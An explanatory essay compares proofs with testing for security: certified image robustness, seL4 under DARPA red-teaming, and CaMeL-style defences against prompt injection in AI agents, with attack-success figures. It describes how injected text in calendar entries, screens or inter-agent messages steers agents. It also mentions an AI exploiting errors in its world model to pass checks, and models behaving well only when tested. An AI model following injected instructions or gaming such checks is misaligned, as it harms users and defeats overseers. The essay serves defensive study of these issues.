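A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented, whereas a test result applies to attacks like the ones tried. For example, a chatbot with no way to send email can't send one, whatever anyone types. A developer can establish this from the list of programs the chatbot can run, without trying any attacks. But the chatbot could still persuade a user to send the email. Security engineers call the assumptions about what an attacker can do a threat model, and a proof doesn't protect against attacks outside it.

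### A guarantee for small changes to a picture

Some image-recognition programs have a guarantee of this kind. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) studied a method that makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and runs the program on all of them. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The final answer is the label the program gives most often.

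Suppose the program gives the top label to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and any other label to at most a share p_B. Then no change to the original picture smaller than R can alter the final answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with black as 0 and white as 1. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. An attacker limited to changes of size 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

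The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, so the program must give many of the same answers on both. In the example, a change of size 1 could at worst reduce the top label's share from 99% to 63%, which still wins the vote. At size 1.16 the share could fall to 50%, and at 1.5 to 25%. These limits hold however the attacker chose the change and however the program works inside.

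Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture. They accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a distance. Like the rule of three, this statistical test assumes that the samples are random draws from the right pool. That assumption holds here because the developer generates the noise.

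The noise also makes the program less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best version for changes of up to 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer under such changes for 49% of pictures. For changes of up to 3, these figures fell to 44% and 12%.

The proof guarantees nothing beyond the certified distance, and some changes that people would barely notice are beyond it. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Brightening each by one step out of 255 is a change of about 1.5, which is more than the 1.16 in the example. The brighter picture might not fool the program, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger distance from the same information, because for any larger change, some program with the same results on the noisy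 copies would give a different answer.

Jailbreaks are harder to cover this way. An attacker can replace every word of a dangerous request and keep its meaning, while changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous. A useful certificate would need a measure of distance that places dangerous requests close together and harmless ones far from them. A developer who had such a measure would already have a very good filter.

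### Attacking verified software

Programmers can sometimes prove that software meets its specification, which is called formal verification. One of the best-known examples is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4's developers used a computer to check their proof. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then used seL4 in HACMS, a programme to protect vehicles such as drones from hackers.

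HACMS gave its red team the design documents, the source code and the results of the developers' analyses. At the start of the program, according to DARPA (2025), the red team could take over the vehicles remotely. At the end, the team tried and failed to take over Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, while it was in the air with two test pilots aboard. The pilots noticed no difference from flying the ordinary version.

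The red team could run its own code on the vehicle's mission computer without breaking in from outside. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that seL4 divided this computer into two compartments. One held the security-critical software, including communication with the ground and with the flight controls. The other held ordinary camera software, and the red team installed its code there. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

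This is a good way to prepare for unfamiliar attacks because the designers didn't have to predict how an attacker would take over the camera. They assumed that someone would and proved that the damage couldn't spread. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that hackers entered a conventional quadcopter, which lacked this separation, through its camera, took control and flew it back to their own base. DARPA brought the verified version to the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2021, and Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reported that everyone who attacked it failed.

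DARPA and the seL4 team were reporting on their own work, and a few failed attacks would be weak evidence by themselves. But these failures support a proof that gives a reason to expect other attacks on the separation to fail. The trials also tested whether the real machine matched the proof's assumptions, which mathematics alone cannot establish.

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and they don't cover timing leaks, in which one program works out another's secrets from how long operations take. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

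A specification can also permit something harmful. One property Fisher lists is that the vehicle will act on every authenticated message it receives. If someone steals the key that authenticates messages, the proof guarantees that the vehicle will act on the thief's messages. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another type of attack that threatens drones built using the HACMS approach.

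### Taking the ability away from the injected text

Limiting the damage can also protect an AI agent from prompt injection. Some designs do this by fixing the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published in 2025. Nasr and colleagues did not attack designs of this kind.

CaMeL builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the agent between two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program that carries out the request. The second reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before each action. One rule might forbid the agent from emailing private data to anyone who isn't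 allowed to see it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The program reads the calendar, has the second model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a calendar entry, the second model may follow them and write nonsense in the email. But it can't add a step or change the address, because the program was complete before either model saw the entry.

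The guarantee therefore covers which actions the agent can take, but not whether the information in them is true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which states such guarantees in a form a computer can check, reaches the same conclusion. In a system split this way, an injection can't add an action, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. Unless the system also tracks where data came from, as CaMeL does, private notes can still end up in a message the plan sends.

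This protection has moderate drawbacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

Narisetty and colleagues also list what lies outside the threat model. CaMeL's inventors demonstrated two ways to leak information through side channels, such as by triggering an error on purpose. CaMeL also doesn't prevent a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, which could matter a lot if someone acts on it. Some jobs require the agent to act on what it reads, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. For these, CaMeL asks the user to approve the action, and users who see many requests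 may stop reading them.

Realistic work contains many such jobs. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested agents on more complex tasks, some of which had helpful instructions in the material the agent had to read. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on older tests did poorly on these. Such results give developers a reason to loosen the rules, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable. A buyer should therefore ask which guarantee the product still has after these changes.

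### When the guarantee stops at the edge of one agent

Many companies now use several agents, with one assigning tasks to the others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. Data that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another in its instructions, which the second agent trusts. They proved that this is possible in any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another.

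Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the software blocks any plan that mixes the two. They compared the arrangements on 949 attack cases for each model.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
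| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored perfectly without protection, so this test can't distinguish an unprotected GPT-5.5 agent from one running multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the unprotected model's score may only reflect the attacks they used, and other researchers have used adaptive attacks to break every leading model they tested. The reason to prefer multi-CaMeL is the argument that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, whatever the attack.

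On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a complete plan in advance, so these losses may keep shrinking as models improve.

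Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out what to do in each situation that might arise. A typical plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one and kept up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, it completed only 28% of the tasks that an unprotected Claude agent completed.

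An attacker can still use what is on the screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, for instance by sending it to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences that cross-checked what the agent saw, but attacks got past both. The proof that nobody can insert a new action still holds, but it gives less protection when the plan already contains general actions, such as clicking wherever the second model points.

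Other researchers are improving the approach. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which also tracks where data came from but lets the planner choose one step at a time. FIDES lost only a little usefulness on AgentDojo, though Foerster and colleagues' version of it for computer screens used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds formal logic to CaMeL so that software can check a plan before running it.

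Independent attackers have done little to test this family of defences. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such tools, attacked one called Progent. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to exploit it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But they used one hand-written attack on a small model, and the changes meant to fool Progent may have made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They say this doesn't establish that such defences will withstand attacks.

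### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee from software to an AI's effects on the world. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept
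- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability, that the AI meets the specification in the world model

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers. The specification would include keeping a safe distance, and the verifier would show that the car keeps it in every situation the model allows. The car would also need a monitor to detect when real conditions no longer match the model, and a simpler backup system to take over.

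The proof can be about what the AI produces instead of the AI itself. If an AI translates an old program into a new language, a checker can verify a proof that both versions do the same thing. Finding the proof may be very hard, but the checker can be a few hundred lines long. If people use only translations that pass, the AI's motives don't matter. This helps when the adversary may be the AI, because a model that behaves well only during tests gains nothing from recognising this test.

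### Is the world model right?

A proof can be correct but useless if its model of the world is wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb could have proved that their predicted yield followed from their model, but the prediction would still have been wrong because the model left out a reaction. Critics of the proposal argue that the world is too complex to model well enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that is safe in the model stays safe for n steps in reality with a probability of at least

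(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The model can also cover a whole range of possible behaviour when behaviour is too hard to predict, as with people. Physicists similarly used pessimistic assumptions when they ruled out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere.

However, ε depends on who chooses the steps. An AI that searches for plans that pass the check may settle on ones that exploit a mistake in the model, much as an attacker finds the rare prompt that a filter misses. ε would then be far higher than the error rate measured in ordinary use.

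Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's knowledge could be spread through billions of numbers that nobody can read, and the verifier needs a model that people can check.

They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is their best reply, because outsiders can then look for mistakes in the assumptions before anyone runs the system. That is a reason to prefer their method to an informal argument, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

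### Can anyone specify harm?

The specification may be a harder problem. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult. They suggest stricter rules that are sufficient for safety even if they forbid some harmless actions, and they would begin with narrow tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This would be valuable, and much easier to specify than "never help anyone cause harm". The proof would cover unknown ways of attacking the machine, but it would not cover a pathogen that somebody designs next year, because that pathogen would not be on the forbidden list.

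They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for. But a developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings can start with a rough statement and correct it when users complain, while a specification for an AI that could take over has to be right the first time.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky writes that proving an AI safe is "not a kind of thing that math can do in principle", and that his institute knew this when it published mathematical papers. He also argues that nobody can get solid statistical guarantees for a space probe, because conditions in flight differ from those in the tests.

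His second argument applies to guarantees based on samples. It is weaker against a proof like seL4's, which covers every input, though that proof also fails if the hardware behaves in a way the proof doesn't assume. On the first point, he and Dalrymple and colleagues are closer than they sound. Dalrymple and colleagues offer guarantees that hold only relative to a world model, and don't claim that mathematics alone can show that an AI is safe in the real world. The two sides disagree about whether people can make the model and the specification good enough for the guarantee to be worth having. People have done so for a drone's computer, but nobody has come close for a superintelligence acting freely in the world.

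The third part, the verifier, has become much easier to build. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and hoped AI would do most of that work. In 2026 AI made machine-checked proofs take far less work, and produced them for several famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had already stated those problems exactly, in some cases more than a century earlier, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI to do no harm.
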